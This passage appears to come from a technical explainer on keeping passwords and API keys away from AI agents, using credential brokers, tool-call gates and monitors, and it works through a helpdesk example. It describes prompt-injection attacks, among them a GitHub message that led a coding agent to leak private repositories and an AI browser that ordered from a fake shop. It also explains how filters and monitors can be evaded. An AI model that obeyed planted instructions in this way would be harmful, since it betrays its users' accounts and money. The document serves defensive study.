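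A simple broker for API keys is a small program that sits between the agent and the internet. In the healthcare design described in *Caging the Agents* (2026), a broker runs beside each agent. The agent sends it a request without a key, and the broker adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. An attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through the broker but cannot copy the key. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a similar option for the company's hosted agents, in which a firewall from the hosting company Vercel adds credentials at the edge of the sandbox.

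CapSeal, a research prototype from April 2026, also limits what each request may do (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026). A request goes through six stages, which are easiest to follow in the paper's example of an agent that has to send a text to an AI service.

First, the agent registers with the broker, which queries the operating system to find out which program is calling rather than relying on the agent to identify itself. Second, the agent requests permission for a particular action, in this case sending data to one path on api.example.com in a fixed format. The request names the API key but doesn't contain it. Third, the broker checks its policy and grants the permission, refuses it or requires further approval. If the request succeeds, the agent receives a handle, an identifier that is useless outside that session.

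To use the permission, the agent sends the handle with its message, a running number, a one-time value and the time, to stop anyone from reusing a recorded request. The broker checks the destination, size and format, and only then adds the key and sends the message. It removes any credentials from the response before passing it to the agent. It can also produce proof of the action from a log whose entries are cryptographically linked so that later changes can be detected.

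CapSeal applies stricter controls to SSH. Many developers let a program use their SSH key through a helper that answers login challenges without revealing the key, but the program can still log in wherever the key works. CapSeal's broker instead runs the remote command itself. It fixes the computer, the user name, the approved form of the command and the number of arguments, and it verifies the remote computer's identity before running anything. In the paper's example, the agent receives at most 2,048 bytes of output.

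Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two baseline systems that gave the agent direct access to credentials. They tested ordinary requests, prompts meant to make the agent reveal a credential, and prompts meant to make it use one in ways that weren't allowed.

| Outcome | Both baselines | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Credential leaked, HTTP | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Credential leaked, SSH | 0.000 | 0.000 |
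| Unauthorised use, HTTP | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Unauthorised use, SSH | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Ordinary requests completed, HTTP and SSH | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Only the first row shows an improvement. The baselines leaked the API key in every run and CapSeal in none, as expected, since only the baselines let the agent have the key. The SSH test cannot show that CapSeal helped, because the baselines leaked nothing either. The same is true of the unauthorised-use test, where no attack succeeded on any system. CapSeal's detailed limits on destinations and commands may well work, but these attacks would have failed without them.

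The prompts were also fixed in advance, so the test did not include an attacker who changed tactics after the broker refused a request. The paper's margin of error for unauthorised use reaches 3.7%, which is consistent with about 100 runs per case, so a rare failure could have gone unnoticed even with these prompts.

The evidence on speed is clearer. Across 500 measured requests per protocol, the broker added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to an HTTP request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command. That nearly doubled the HTTP time, but only because the test server was on the same machine and answered in 0.160 milliseconds. An agent's model typically takes seconds to respond, so nobody would notice the added delay. Waiting for a person to approve a request would add far more.

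*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports a small study of whether a commercial product keeps a credential secret when it is used with real outside services. The researchers all work for Corvic AI, which makes the product. On 27 September 2026, they ran code in the product's sandbox that could request the use of a GitHub credential but not read it. A request to GitHub succeeded. The credential did not appear in the environment variables or any of the file locations they checked, and the broker did not attach it to requests to other sites, including three that send back whatever they receive. All 16 checks gave the expected results, but the researchers did not test redirected requests or a hostile version of an approved service.

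One connection in the study failed because an economic data service required its key in the web address, and the broker had put it in a different part of the request. The key stayed secret, but the request returned no data. A broker has to send each credential the way the service requires, and companies that find this too much trouble to set up may go back to giving the agent the key.

### Key services and hardware modules

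Banks used hardware security modules to protect keys in this way long before AI agents existed. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that creates a key inside itself and never releases it in readable form. A program sends the module encrypted data, and the module decrypts it with the key and returns the result. Cloud companies rent out the same function as a key management service, and many laptops and phones have a small chip that does a similar job.

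If a company encrypts its passwords with a key held in such a module, a thief who copies the encrypted passwords cannot read them, and the key is not on the company's disks to be found. An intruder who takes over a program allowed to use the module can still use it to decrypt the passwords, but the requests have to go through the module or the service around it. The company can log them, limit their number and cut the program off. The same limits would apply to password guessing if the module held the secret key for NIST's additional hashing step.

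These services protect the key, but not necessarily what it decrypts. If the helpdesk assistant had permission to call the decryption service, the service would return Dana's password in readable form, and the harness would add it to the context. For the password to stay hidden, the broker has to call the service, use the password itself and give the agent only the outcome.

Jin and colleagues point out a related assumption in key services, which let an application use a key without exporting it. These services were designed for applications whose behaviour the company trusts. An ordinary payroll program requests only the decryptions its developers wrote into it, but an agent may request others because of a sentence in an email.

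Some newer login methods avoid the problem because they have no password to return. With a passkey, a device holds a private key and uses it to sign a fresh random challenge from the website. The signature proves the device has the key but cannot be reused for the next login. The browser, not the user, tells the device which site is asking, so a fake site cannot obtain a signature that works on the real one. Passkeys normally require a fingerprint or similar gesture each time, which makes them awkward for an agent working alone.

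Ganesan proposes a version for agents in which a separate program would keep one hardware-protected key for each service. The harness would take the service's address from the live connection, so the model could not supply a false one. A person would use an ordinary passkey to sign a mandate in advance, specifying which services and actions the agent may use the keys for and when that permission ends. Nobody has yet built the full system, and it would need the services' cooperation. If a website accepts only a password, someone still has to store it and type it in.

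### Misusing a secret without reading it

The main objection to brokers is that attackers often want the money, files or account that a password protects, and an agent with permission to use the password can deliver those without ever seeing it. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none.

In a 2025 incident that Ganesan describes, someone posted a malicious message in a public GitHub repository. A coding agent read the message, followed its instructions and published the contents of its user's private repositories. The agent's token gave access to every repository the user could reach. Even if a broker had hidden the token from the agent, the agent could still have copied the private files, because the token would have allowed each request.

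Saved payment details carry the same risk. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) describes a test in which researchers set up an imitation of Walmart's online shop and told Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to order an Apple Watch there. Comet sometimes placed the order within seconds, using the address and card number its user had saved, and never asked the user to confirm. Hiding the card number from the model would not have protected the buyer if the browser had still filled it in wherever the agent requested it.

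Kenney and colleagues take the objection seriously in assessing their own product. They used their own judgment, not measurements, to score several threats by likelihood and harm, with 25 as the worst possible score. With the broker, the score for secrets pasted into prompts fell from 25 to 4, but the score for prompt injection fell only from 25 to 12. The score for a credential with more permissions than its task needs fell from 20 to 15. This pattern makes sense because a broker does not change a credential's permissions.

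Keeping a key in a broker limits how long and from where an attacker can use it. A stolen key works from any computer until someone cancels it, perhaps months later. An attacker who controls only the agent has to send every request through the broker, which records the requests and can stop accepting them at any time. Kenney and colleagues therefore lowered their score for the reuse of long-lived tokens from 20 to 8.

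The broker has to restrict how the secret is used as well as hide it, because an AI can still misuse a password it cannot read. Suppose the helpdesk assistant can have a broker use an administrator's account to send password reset links. An attacker could plant an instruction in a support ticket to send Dana's link to a stranger's address, or to reset everyone's password at once. The broker could restrict the destination by connecting only to the company's own account server. It could restrict the purpose by allowing only one action, sending a reset link to the address already on file. It could also restrict the amount to one account per ticket and perhaps twenty an hour, so that a successful attack affects a few people instead of the whole company.

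Existing designs do part of this. 1Password restricts the destination by checking that the page matches the saved login, but it leaves the purpose to the person who reads the prompt. The program in *Caging the Agents* restricts destinations, the number of requests and the size of each one. CapSeal also restricts the form of the message or command. None of these would necessarily catch an expensive purchase at an approved shop. To do that, a broker would also need to know the price and a spending limit.

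A person's approval can be equally specific. In Ganesan's design, the system sends a summary of each high-risk action to the user's phone, and the user's signature authorizes only that action. Approving one reset link would not approve a second. A general approval such as "allow access to this account" lets the agent do anything the account permits.

A broker can still be useful when a key is tightly restricted. Anthropic considered relying on narrow permissions to protect the tokens in its own agent service, but decided that this would mean guessing what Claude could not do with a limited token, and that such a guess becomes less safe as models improve. Instead, it put the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. For a code repository, trusted software uses the access token while setting up the sandbox, and the agent can then fetch and send code without handling the token. Tokens for other tools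 stay in a vault, and a separate program calls the tools for the agent.

The credential itself can also carry restrictions. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate accounts for reading and for changing data, so that an agent preparing a report cannot delete the records it reads. For the helpdesk, the broker would have an account that can only send reset links. Even if someone bypassed the broker's rules, the account server would refuse to show them Dana's files. The company would still have to check that each request for a reset link is legitimate before the broker acts on it.

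## Checking each action before it runs

A tool-call gate is the part of the harness that decides whether each tool call may run. It can check whether someone should get a reset link before a broker sends it.

Suppose the company now lets its helpdesk assistant serve customers as well as staff, and gives it three tools. `reset_password` sends a reset link to an email address, `read_customer_record` looks up an account, and `run_command` runs any command on a support server so that the assistant can diagnose faults. One of the customers is Omar.

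### What a gate reads and returns

The gate reads the tool's name, its arguments, the user's identity and the history of the session. The model writes the name and the arguments, so the gate treats both as untrusted. The identity comes from the login system. The history has to come from a log that the harness keeps, because the model may repeat something false that it read. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate that takes its facts only from real tool results and the user's own messages. If a web page contains a claim that the user has approved a payment and the model repeats it, the gate still has no record of an approval.

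The gate returns "allow", "deny" or "ask". "Ask" holds the call until a person confirms it. In LEANGUARD, the system that checks tool calls against a policy written in Lean, a confirmation covers one action with its exact arguments and works only once. Yu and colleagues' gate also accepts each confirmation only once, which can be inconvenient. In one of their tests, a customer approved a flight booking, the booking failed because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again without asking. The gate blocked the second attempt, and the agent transferred the customer to a human. The rule is still sensible, because an agent that retries may change the details the customer approved.

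An agent can often correct a denied action if the refusal includes an explanation. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare refusal with one that included the broken rule and a hint. The more detailed refusals reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised the number of denied actions that agents later completed properly from 34 to 48.

A gate should deny the call when it fails. If the harness ran calls whenever the gate crashed or timed out, anyone who could cause a crash could switch off the protection. Missing data can have the same effect without a crash. For example, if a rule refuses password resets for accounts under a fraud hold and the fraud database is offline, a program that treats the failed lookup as "no hold" will send the reset link. LEANGUARD avoids this by treating "no hold" and "could not check" as different results, and it allows a call only if every relevant check finishes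 without an error.

The wording of a rule matters for the same reason. A rule that requires a fact, such as a completed identity check, blocks the call when the fact is missing, whereas a rule that forbids a condition allows the call if nobody has recorded the condition. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer requirements for anything that involves permission or confirmation. Denying on failure means that an outage also stops genuine resets, so the company needs staff who can handle them.

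### A policy for the helpdesk

A first version of the helpdesk's policy might look like this:

```
tools: reset_password, read_customer_record, run_command
       (there is no decryption tool)

read_customer_record(customer):
    require identity_check_passed(customer)
    run the lookup
    delete password fields from the result

reset_password(customer, address):
    require identity_check_passed(customer)
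    require address == address_on_file(customer)
    ask the customer to confirm

run_command(command):
    deny if the command names a decryption or password program
    otherwise allow

any other tool, missing fact or error: deny
```

The login system records that a customer has passed the identity check, for instance by entering a code from a phone. The model cannot change that record.

Omar passes the identity check and writes that he has forgotten his password. The model produces a call to `reset_password` with Omar's account and the address on file. The gate finds the identity check in its log, compares the address with the one in the database and prompts Omar to confirm. The harness then sends the link. If Omar had skipped the identity check, the gate would have denied the call and reported the missing step, and the agent could have started the check and tried again.

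Next, someone who has passed the check for Omar's account asks for the stored password. The agent has no decryption tool. It can look up the record, but the harness deletes the password field before the result enters the context. The harness should delete the field even if it holds only a hash, because someone could use the hash to test guesses.

That deletion happens after the gate allows the call. Checking calls alone would not be enough. Sankar and colleagues found 289 attacks that succeeded despite their gate, and the gate had not allowed a call that changed anything in any of them. The harm was in the agent's written replies, two of which leaked a credential.

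### Banning names or removing permissions

The same person now asks the agent to get the password with `run_command`. The policy's rule for that tool is a denylist, which blocks any command that names a listed program and allows everything else. However, many programs can read a file or query a database, and a program can have more than one name, so whoever writes the denylist has to think of every route in advance.

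An allowlist permits only the actions it lists, so it blocks even those that nobody thought to forbid. It is the better default, but listing permitted programs by name does little to limit what those programs can access. A text-search program that the agent needs for reading error logs, for example, can also print a password file if the operating system lets it open that file.

Removing the permission works better. The company can run the agent's commands under an operating-system account that cannot open the customer database or any decryption key. The operating system then refuses the access, whichever program the agent uses. The corrected rule combines this with a short allowlist:

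```
run_command(command):
    allow only: show_service_status, show_error_log
    run under an account with no access to customer data or keys
```

The company could also replace `run_command` with two tools that do only those things. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a gate works best with narrow tools. A payment tool takes a recipient and an amount as arguments, so a rule can restrict both. When the argument is a whole program, a rule would have to work out what the program does. The researchers therefore disabled a tool for running Python code before they tested their gate, and required the gate's policies to name the permitted shell commands.

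LEANGUARD refuses any call whose effect it cannot determine. In Sankar and colleagues' tests, it refused 5,792 calls for this reason, including 2,728 general shell commands. This is safe, but it prevents agents that need the shell from doing their work.

### Where the address came from

An email now arrives in the support inbox. The sender claims to be Omar, says he has lost access to his old mailbox and asks for a reset link at a new address. The real Omar has passed the identity check and is chatting with the agent about his account. The agent reads the inbox for background and calls `reset_password` with the address from the email.

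The policy blocks this call because the new address doesn't match the one on file. This check is no longer enough once the company adds a tool for updating contact details. The agent could copy the address from the email into Omar's record and then request a reset to the address on file. Both calls are for a customer who has passed the identity check, and the address in the second call matches the record. To stop this, the gate needs a record that the address came from an email.

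Free text causes a similar problem. A customer record may contain both a contact field that only the account system can change and notes that staff paste in from customers' messages. A gate that accepts any address in the record will also accept one from the notes.

Gates that track the origin of data draw heavily on CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. CaMeL turns the user's request into a program and labels each value the program handles with its source. Rules can then stop sensitive actions from using values that came from untrusted sources. According to Yu and colleagues, CaMeL eliminated successful attacks for some models and completed 77% of tasks in its best-known configuration, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL fixes the steps in advance, so it suits tasks with predictable steps. Later systems let the agent choose its steps as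 it works, and they check each one before it runs.

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tracks the origins of individual arguments, which fits the reset address well. The system trusts three origins: the user's own request, material from an authenticated sender whom the user named, and protected fields in the user's records. A program outside the agent labels everything the agent reads. Before an action that changes something, the gate checks that each sensitive value appears in full in a source that the task's rules accept.

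The same check applies when the agent writes to a protected record, so the address from the email could not have been saved in Omar's contact field. Rewording the email does not change the result, because no model reads it during the check. A signature proves who sent a message, but the check also requires that the user asked the agent to rely on that sender.

Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted instructions. With GPT-4o-mini, an old model, ROPE reduced the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%. The share of tasks the agent completed without an attack also fell, from 46.7% to 36.7%.

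ROPE protects a user from outsiders, but a helpdesk must also protect an account from the person typing. If a thief passes the identity check and types a new address into the chat, ROPE's standard rule for protected records would accept it, because that rule also allows values from the user's request. ROPE's rule language can express the stricter rule a helpdesk would need, which accepts only the address on file.

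### Where the rules come from

One person can write the helpdesk policy by hand because it covers three tools. A company with hundreds of tools and a long manual of procedures needs another way to produce rules and keep them correct. Four systems from 2026 do this in different ways.

#### Rules about what happened earlier

FORGE is the system that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, first released in February. People write its rules in Datalog, a language for querying databases, or have a model translate them from English before the agent starts work. One of the paper's examples is a single line:

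`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

A FORGE rule blocks an action if it sends something outside the organisation, carries sensitive data, and has been influenced by untrusted material. To track that influence, FORGE keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, linking each event to the earlier events that may have affected it. An event counts as tainted if it depends on untrusted input, either directly or through other events. If any rule denies an action, FORGE blocks it even if other rules allow it.

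In the helpdesk example, the hostile email would taint the model's next message, the change of address and the later reset. But every output of a model depends on its whole context, so once the agent has read one untrusted email, a strict rule would also block Omar's genuine reset.

Palumbo and colleagues tested two policies for blocking an agent's actions. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted text is meant to divert an agent from banking, travel and office tasks. The first policy blocked important actions whenever the context contained untrusted material, and the agent completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks. The second checked where each of an action's arguments came from and whether the user had asked for the action, and the agent completed 62.5%. With neither policy, it completed 83.7%. Both policies reduced attack success from 14.1% to less than 1%.

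Rules based on earlier actions can also enforce an order of steps, such as an identity check before a reset. In one test, agents had to get a supervisor's approval before they queried a US government database of drug labels. When this rule wasn't enforced, they made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs. When it was, they made none and still got all 15 answers right. In another deployment, FORGE stopped a coding agent from publishing code until a scan for exposed secrets had covered every recent edit.

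The guarantee depends on an accurate record of events and on Anderson's first condition, that no action bypasses the monitor. FORGE intercepts tool calls in several agent frameworks and requests made through two common web libraries, but a program that opens its own network connection can bypass it.

#### Rules for a single task

A fixed policy suits a helpdesk better than it does a personal assistant, which may need to send money for one request and must never do so for the next. Sapien, released in October 2026, has a model write a new policy for each task. The model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions but no emails or web pages, so instructions planted there cannot influence the policy. Ordinary code then enforces the policy.

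For the request "reset my password", a policy in Sapien's notation could read:

```
read_customer_record(customer="omar")@record .
reset_password(customer="omar", address=PREDICATE(on_file))
```

The full stop means "and then", so the gate denies a reset attempted before the lookup. The label `@record` saves the result of the lookup, and the short function `on_file` compares the proposed address with the saved one. The policy permits each call once and denies everything else.

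Some requests cannot be turned into a policy in advance. If a user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, Sapien first permits only the call that fetches the list, then generates rules for the tasks it finds there. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore influence those rules, although the user chose to rely on the list.

Tiffany and colleagues tested the policies by assuming that an attacker had complete control of the agent, then searching for any series of permitted calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, Sapien's policies blocked 93% to 95% of the attacks, compared with 83% to 87% for a simple list of allowed tools for each task. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, the researchers designed attacks around tools that the task needed. Sapien blocked 64.6% of those attacks, and the tool lists blocked 32.4%. More than four-fifths of the attacks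 that got past Sapien depended on the meaning of some text, usually the contents of a permitted message or file, which is much harder for a check to recognise.

Sapien assumes that the user's request is legitimate. If a stranger asked the helpdesk to send Omar's reset link to a new address, the model could write a policy that permits it. A helpdesk could use Sapien to keep an agent on task, but the company's own rules about who may reset what would have to take priority.

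#### Rules from a company's documents

Most companies already have written procedures, and NOMOS, also from October 2026, turns them into rules for a gate. A model reads each clause and proposes rules, choosing the conditions from a fixed list. It does this five times, and NOMOS keeps only the rules proposed in at least three attempts. Ordinary code then checks for rules that cannot work.

An online shop's policy required the agent to authenticate the customer at the beginning of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools that perform it, so no customer could have been authenticated. The code repaired the rule by exempting those two tools. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in an experiment, eight of the 14 rules for an airline and three of the five for the shop could not work.

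Yu and colleagues tested the finished gate on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, and counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules. The gate reduced the share of data-changing calls that broke a rule from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline conversations and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the shop conversations.

NOMOS turned a one-page policy written for AgentDojo's banking tasks into three rules. One requires any new password to come from the account holder in the conversation, so an instruction hidden in a document cannot set it. None of the 288 attack attempts reached its goal, compared with 46.5% without the gate. In eight of those attempts, however, the agent sent an unrequested payment to someone the user had paid before. The rules allow payments to anyone in the transaction history, and the check for whether a payment had been requested was too loose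 to block these.

#### Rules with a proof

In the systems above, a bug in the gate could make it apply a correct rule wrongly. LEANGUARD, released in November 2026, addresses that risk with a proof. Its policies combine permissions, requirements and prohibitions that can refer to earlier events, such as whether the agent has already looked up an order. Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of these policies mathematically and proved that the gate allows a call only if the policy allows it under that definition. Lean checks the proofs once, when the developers build the policy, so the gate doesn't have to prove anything during a conversation.

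Sankar and colleagues recorded no forbidden calls on τ²-bench with LEANGUARD, and at least 33 without it. The zero follows from LEANGUARD's construction, because the same rules define a forbidden call and determine what may run. A separate model provided a less circular measure by judging the conversations against the benchmark's original written policy. It found a violation in 9.7% of conversations without LEANGUARD and 6.5% with it. The judge made mistakes, so the true effect is uncertain, but some violations clearly lay outside the formal rules.

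For a second benchmark, the researchers wrote a policy under which nobody can authorise certain operations, including exporting credentials, erasing audit logs and disabling security controls. A helpdesk could ban the export of password records in the same way, without describing every bad reason for wanting them.

### Task success and running time

A gate adds little delay, and its effect on ordinary work varies widely. The table compares the same agents with and without each gate.

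| System and test | Tasks completed, no gate | Tasks completed, gate | Time per task, no gate | Time per task, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE, airline | 74.7% | 81.5% | 67.1 s | 70.7 s |
| FORGE, shop | 86.3% | 87.4% | 63.8 s | 63.6 s |
| Sapien, Toolathlon | 56.3% | 53.8% | 548 s | 679 s |
| NOMOS, airline | 39.2% | 47.6% | 20.1 s | 21.3 s |
| NOMOS, shop | 52.4% | 50.2% | not reported | not reported |
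| LEANGUARD, customer service | 72.7% | 70.9% | not reported | not reported |

The systems ran with different models, so the rows are not a ranking. Sapien's completion rates come from 80 runs with four models, and its times come from a larger set of tasks with one model. LEANGUARD's figures are for the version that explains its refusals. When it refused without explanation, its agents completed 68.9% of tasks.

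Agents with a gate sometimes did better because a forbidden change to an airline booking also spoils the result the benchmark checks. Blocking the change gives the agent another chance to do the task properly. The gain was largest for models that broke many rules. With FORGE, GPT-5.2 rose from 63.0% to 77.5% on the airline tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. Newer models that follow policies more reliably may therefore gain less.

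The checks themselves take almost no time. NOMOS needs about three microseconds per call, FORGE typically needs less than a millisecond, and Sapien needs less than a millisecond unless a rule requires a model's judgment. Most of Sapien's extra time goes into writing the policy, which took an average of 148 seconds per task on Toolathlon. Having a model review every important call is also slow. Yu and colleagues built such a reviewer for comparison, and conversations took 74% longer with it than with their gate.

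These checks can block many legitimate tasks when those tasks resemble attacks. On AgentDojo's tasks for the workplace chat service Slack, NOMOS reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 90.5% to 14.3%. Those tasks often involve opening a link or messaging a channel that the agent found by reading, and the rules allowed only targets that the user had named. Completion of ordinary tasks also fell on LEANGUARD's second benchmark, from 53.1% to 12.5% overall, when the researchers gave the agents no permission to change anything. It stayed at about 75% in the telecom tasks, which rarely require changes.

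Password resets are among the easier actions to check. The correct address is already in a protected record, so the agent has no legitimate reason to take one from an email.

### When the rule itself is wrong

A gate can perfectly enforce a bad rule. If a thief changed Omar's contact address last month, the helpdesk policy sends the reset link to the thief. If Omar really has lost access to his old mailbox, the policy locks him out of his account. No proof about the gate would reveal either problem, because the gate follows the policy in both cases.

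All four systems offer some protection against faulty rules, but mostly against errors in translating a policy rather than errors in the policy itself. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every written requirement has a matching rule and every rule has a basis in the written text. Because Datalog is a formal language, software can also search for rules that contradict each other or can never affect a decision.

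Before a gate goes live, Yu and colleagues test it by replaying recorded conversations from an agent without one and counting how often each rule would have refused a call in a conversation that ended well. Under a telecom company's policy, agents had to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model had turned this into a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue, the only time an agent should request it. In the replay, the rule refused 47 of 49 such requests, and the software flagged the rule. The helpdesk could test its policy on last month's resets in the same way.

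The replay flags a rule only if that rule refuses at least 90% of the calls to some tool, so it misses less obvious mistakes. One airline rule stopped customers with basic economy tickets from upgrading their cabin, although the written policy allows it. The handwritten rules used as an independent check contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets could not expose it. The researchers found it only after another model reviewed the refusals against the full policy and they checked the disputed cases against the records.

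Missing rules are harder to find than faulty ones, because they never block an action. NOMOS proposed rules from only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the shop policy's twelve. Sankar and colleagues reviewed their rules by hand and later audited 88 conversations that their judge had flagged. They found requirements they had never formalised and a few cases in which the system had recorded a customer's approval incorrectly, neither of which their proofs covered.

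Policies written for a single task get less scrutiny, since nobody reads them before the agent starts. In Sapien, the model checks its own draft against a checklist but still makes mistakes, such as requiring the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database entry is "London Luxury". A vague request also produces a loose policy. If a user asks the agent to reply to Bob and the inbox has messages from two Bobs, the policy may permit a reply to either. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could ask the user which Bob they mean.

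A question like that helps when the user knows the answer and has no reason to lie. At a helpdesk, a thief would confirm the new address. Replaying last month's resets would not reveal the theft either, because a link sent to an address the thief had changed looks like any other successful reset in the log.

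## What a check can recognise

The helpdesk's gate would send Omar's reset link to a thief because that reset looks the same in the log as a legitimate one. Better rules can catch some of these cases, but not all. Sometimes the facts that make an action wrong don't appear in the steps a gate can observe, and sometimes working them out takes more computing power than the gate has.

### Rules that a monitor can enforce

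*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) sets out which rules a program can enforce by watching another program run and stopping it just before a violation. Reference monitors, firewalls and tool-call gates all work this way. A gate usually refuses one action and lets the agent continue, but Schneider treats this as essentially the same mechanism.

A monitor of this kind has access only to the steps a program has taken so far, not to what it will do next or what it would have done with different data. Schneider used this limit to derive three conditions that a rule must meet to be enforceable. The monitor must be able to check each run without comparing it with other possible runs. Once a run breaks the rule, no later step may put it right, because the program could stop before reaching that step. Every violation must also be detectable after a finite number of steps.

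A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property, which in this field means a rule that some bad event never happens. The definition fits on one line:

`σ ∉ Γ  ⇒  ∃i ∀τ : σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ`

Γ is the set of permitted runs and σ is one particular run. If σ is not permitted, then after some number of steps i, no continuation τ could make it permitted, so the violation happens at a definite moment. In the more practical summary by Basin et al. (2012), the sequence of actions must be enough to show whether a run complies, and nothing bad may happen at any point in a compliant run.

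Enforcing such a rule can take very little memory. In Schneider's example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". It switches to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on it rejects any attempt to send. A helpdesk could use the same two states to stop its assistant from sending email once the assistant has opened a password record.

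Here are three rules the helpdesk might want, sorted by Schneider's test:

| Rule | Moment of violation | Can a monitor enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never call the decryption tool | The attempted call | Yes |
| Allow at most five wrong PINs per account | The sixth attempt | Yes |
| Never help anyone learn a password | None that shows in a single run | No |

The last rule concerns information flow, meaning what people can infer about a secret from a system's behaviour. Suppose Dana's password is in the assistant's context, a colleague asks whether it contains a digit, and the assistant replies "no". The colleague learns that the password has no digit if the assistant answers truthfully, but learns nothing if it would give the same reply about any password. The monitor can't distinguish these two versions of the assistant from this exchange, because they differ only in how they would have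 replied if Dana had chosen another password.

Blocking an answer can itself leak information. If software suppresses the assistant's answer only when it would have been "yes", the person asking can take silence to mean "yes". Safety properties don't have this problem, because forbidding more of a program's possible runs never violates one.

For that reason, a monitor can enforce a stricter rule than the one the company wants. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent information flow do this. The helpdesk's stricter rule could be that the harness never puts a password, or anything calculated from one, into the context. A violation then happens at a definite moment, when the harness adds the data. However, the rule also forbids harmless help, such as telling Dana that a new password is too similar to the old one. Schneider points out that in the extreme case, a rule that forbids every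 run satisfies any safety property but leaves the program useless.

These limits apply to monitors that only observe a program as it runs. A tool that analyses the code beforehand can also cover runs that never happen, and Schneider leaves open how much more it could enforce. A broker's code may be short enough to analyse this way, but nobody can do the same with the weights of a large language model, which is another reason to keep the password in the broker.

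### Filters with less computing power than the model

Schneider assumes that a monitor can recognise a bad step. This is reasonable when the step is a call to a named tool, but much less so when a filter has to decide whether free text is harmful.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, argue that some harmful prompts are beyond any such filter. The group includes the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, and the argument borrows its tools from cryptography. It has four premises:

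1. The company doesn't trust the model, and some prompts would make the model produce harmful output.
2. Innocent prompts are numerous and varied, and the filter must let nearly all of them through. Otherwise it could simply reject everything.
3. The filter runs much faster than the model. Its developers can try prompts on the model while building the filter, but the filter in use doesn't have full access to the model's weights.
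4. Time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that anyone can lock quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computing, which has to happen one step after another.

Ball and colleagues prove from these premises that, for any source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a matching source of harmful prompts that together defeat every such filter. The model has enough computing power to act on a harmful prompt's meaning, but the filter doesn't have enough to tell that prompt from an innocent one.

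The third premise is open to challenge, because a company could pay for a stronger filter. Ball and colleagues reply that a filter as powerful as the model could replace the model, and that the company would then have to ask whether the filter is trustworthy. Their premise fits small, cheap classifiers well, but it applies less clearly to a reviewer such as Chrome's critic, which may not be much weaker than the agent it reviews.

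The fourth premise is an unproven assumption. The original time-lock puzzle, from 1996, depends on a long chain of calculations with the product of two large primes. Someone who found those primes could skip most of the work.

The theorem also proves less than its title might suggest. It shows that some models cannot be protected by a filter of this kind, not that every filter on every model fails. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but answer that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 attack on programs running on the Ethereum blockchain that took more than $60 million. That is a good reason not to rely on a filter alone, but a company still has to test its own filter to learn how often it will fail.

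Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for filters on a model's replies, and this one holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It applies when the harm in a reply is hard to judge, and they note that a filter is trivial to build when the harm is easy to judge.

Both results concern harmful content that the model can produce, which differs from a password withheld from it. Suppose a disguised request for Dana's password gets past a filter and the model tries to comply. If the password is in neither the weights nor the context, the model can only guess or call a tool. If it calls `reset_password`, the gate compares the proposed address with the one on file, which takes almost no computation and doesn't depend on what the prompt meant. The theorems don't apply to that comparison, but they matter again if the tool accepts free text or a whole program as its argument.

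If the password is in the model's context, a filter can easily detect an exact copy of it in a reply, but a reply can also reveal something about the password without containing any of it.

### Answers that add up

Suppose the helpdesk identifies customers by a random four-digit PIN. There are 10,000 possible PINs, so a stranger who gets five guesses has a 0.05% chance of finding the right one. Each wrong guess rules out one PIN, so a stranger with unlimited guesses will eventually find it.

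Asking "is it 5000 or higher?" reveals more, because either answer rules out half the possibilities. There are only 2^k possible combinations of k yes-or-no answers, so k questions can distinguish at most 2^k PINs. Thirteen questions can distinguish only 8,192 of the 10,000 four-digit PINs, but fourteen can distinguish up to 16,384, so fourteen well-chosen questions are always enough to find the PIN.

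| Answers given | Chance of success with exact guesses only | Chance with any yes-or-no questions, then one guess |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 10.24% |
| 14 | 0.14% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

A filter that judged each reply separately might allow all fourteen, since none of them contains the PIN or comes close to it.

Making a secret longer protects it much less against yes-or-no questions about it than against guesses. A random password of 12 letters and digits has about 3 × 10^21 possibilities, far too many to try at a login page, but 72 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it.

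The company can therefore limit both the kind of question its software answers and the number of answers it gives. A login page only has to answer whether a typed password is exactly right. If the password stays out of the assistant's context and no tool reports anything else about it, the software can't answer any other kind of question about the password. An assistant with the password in its context could.

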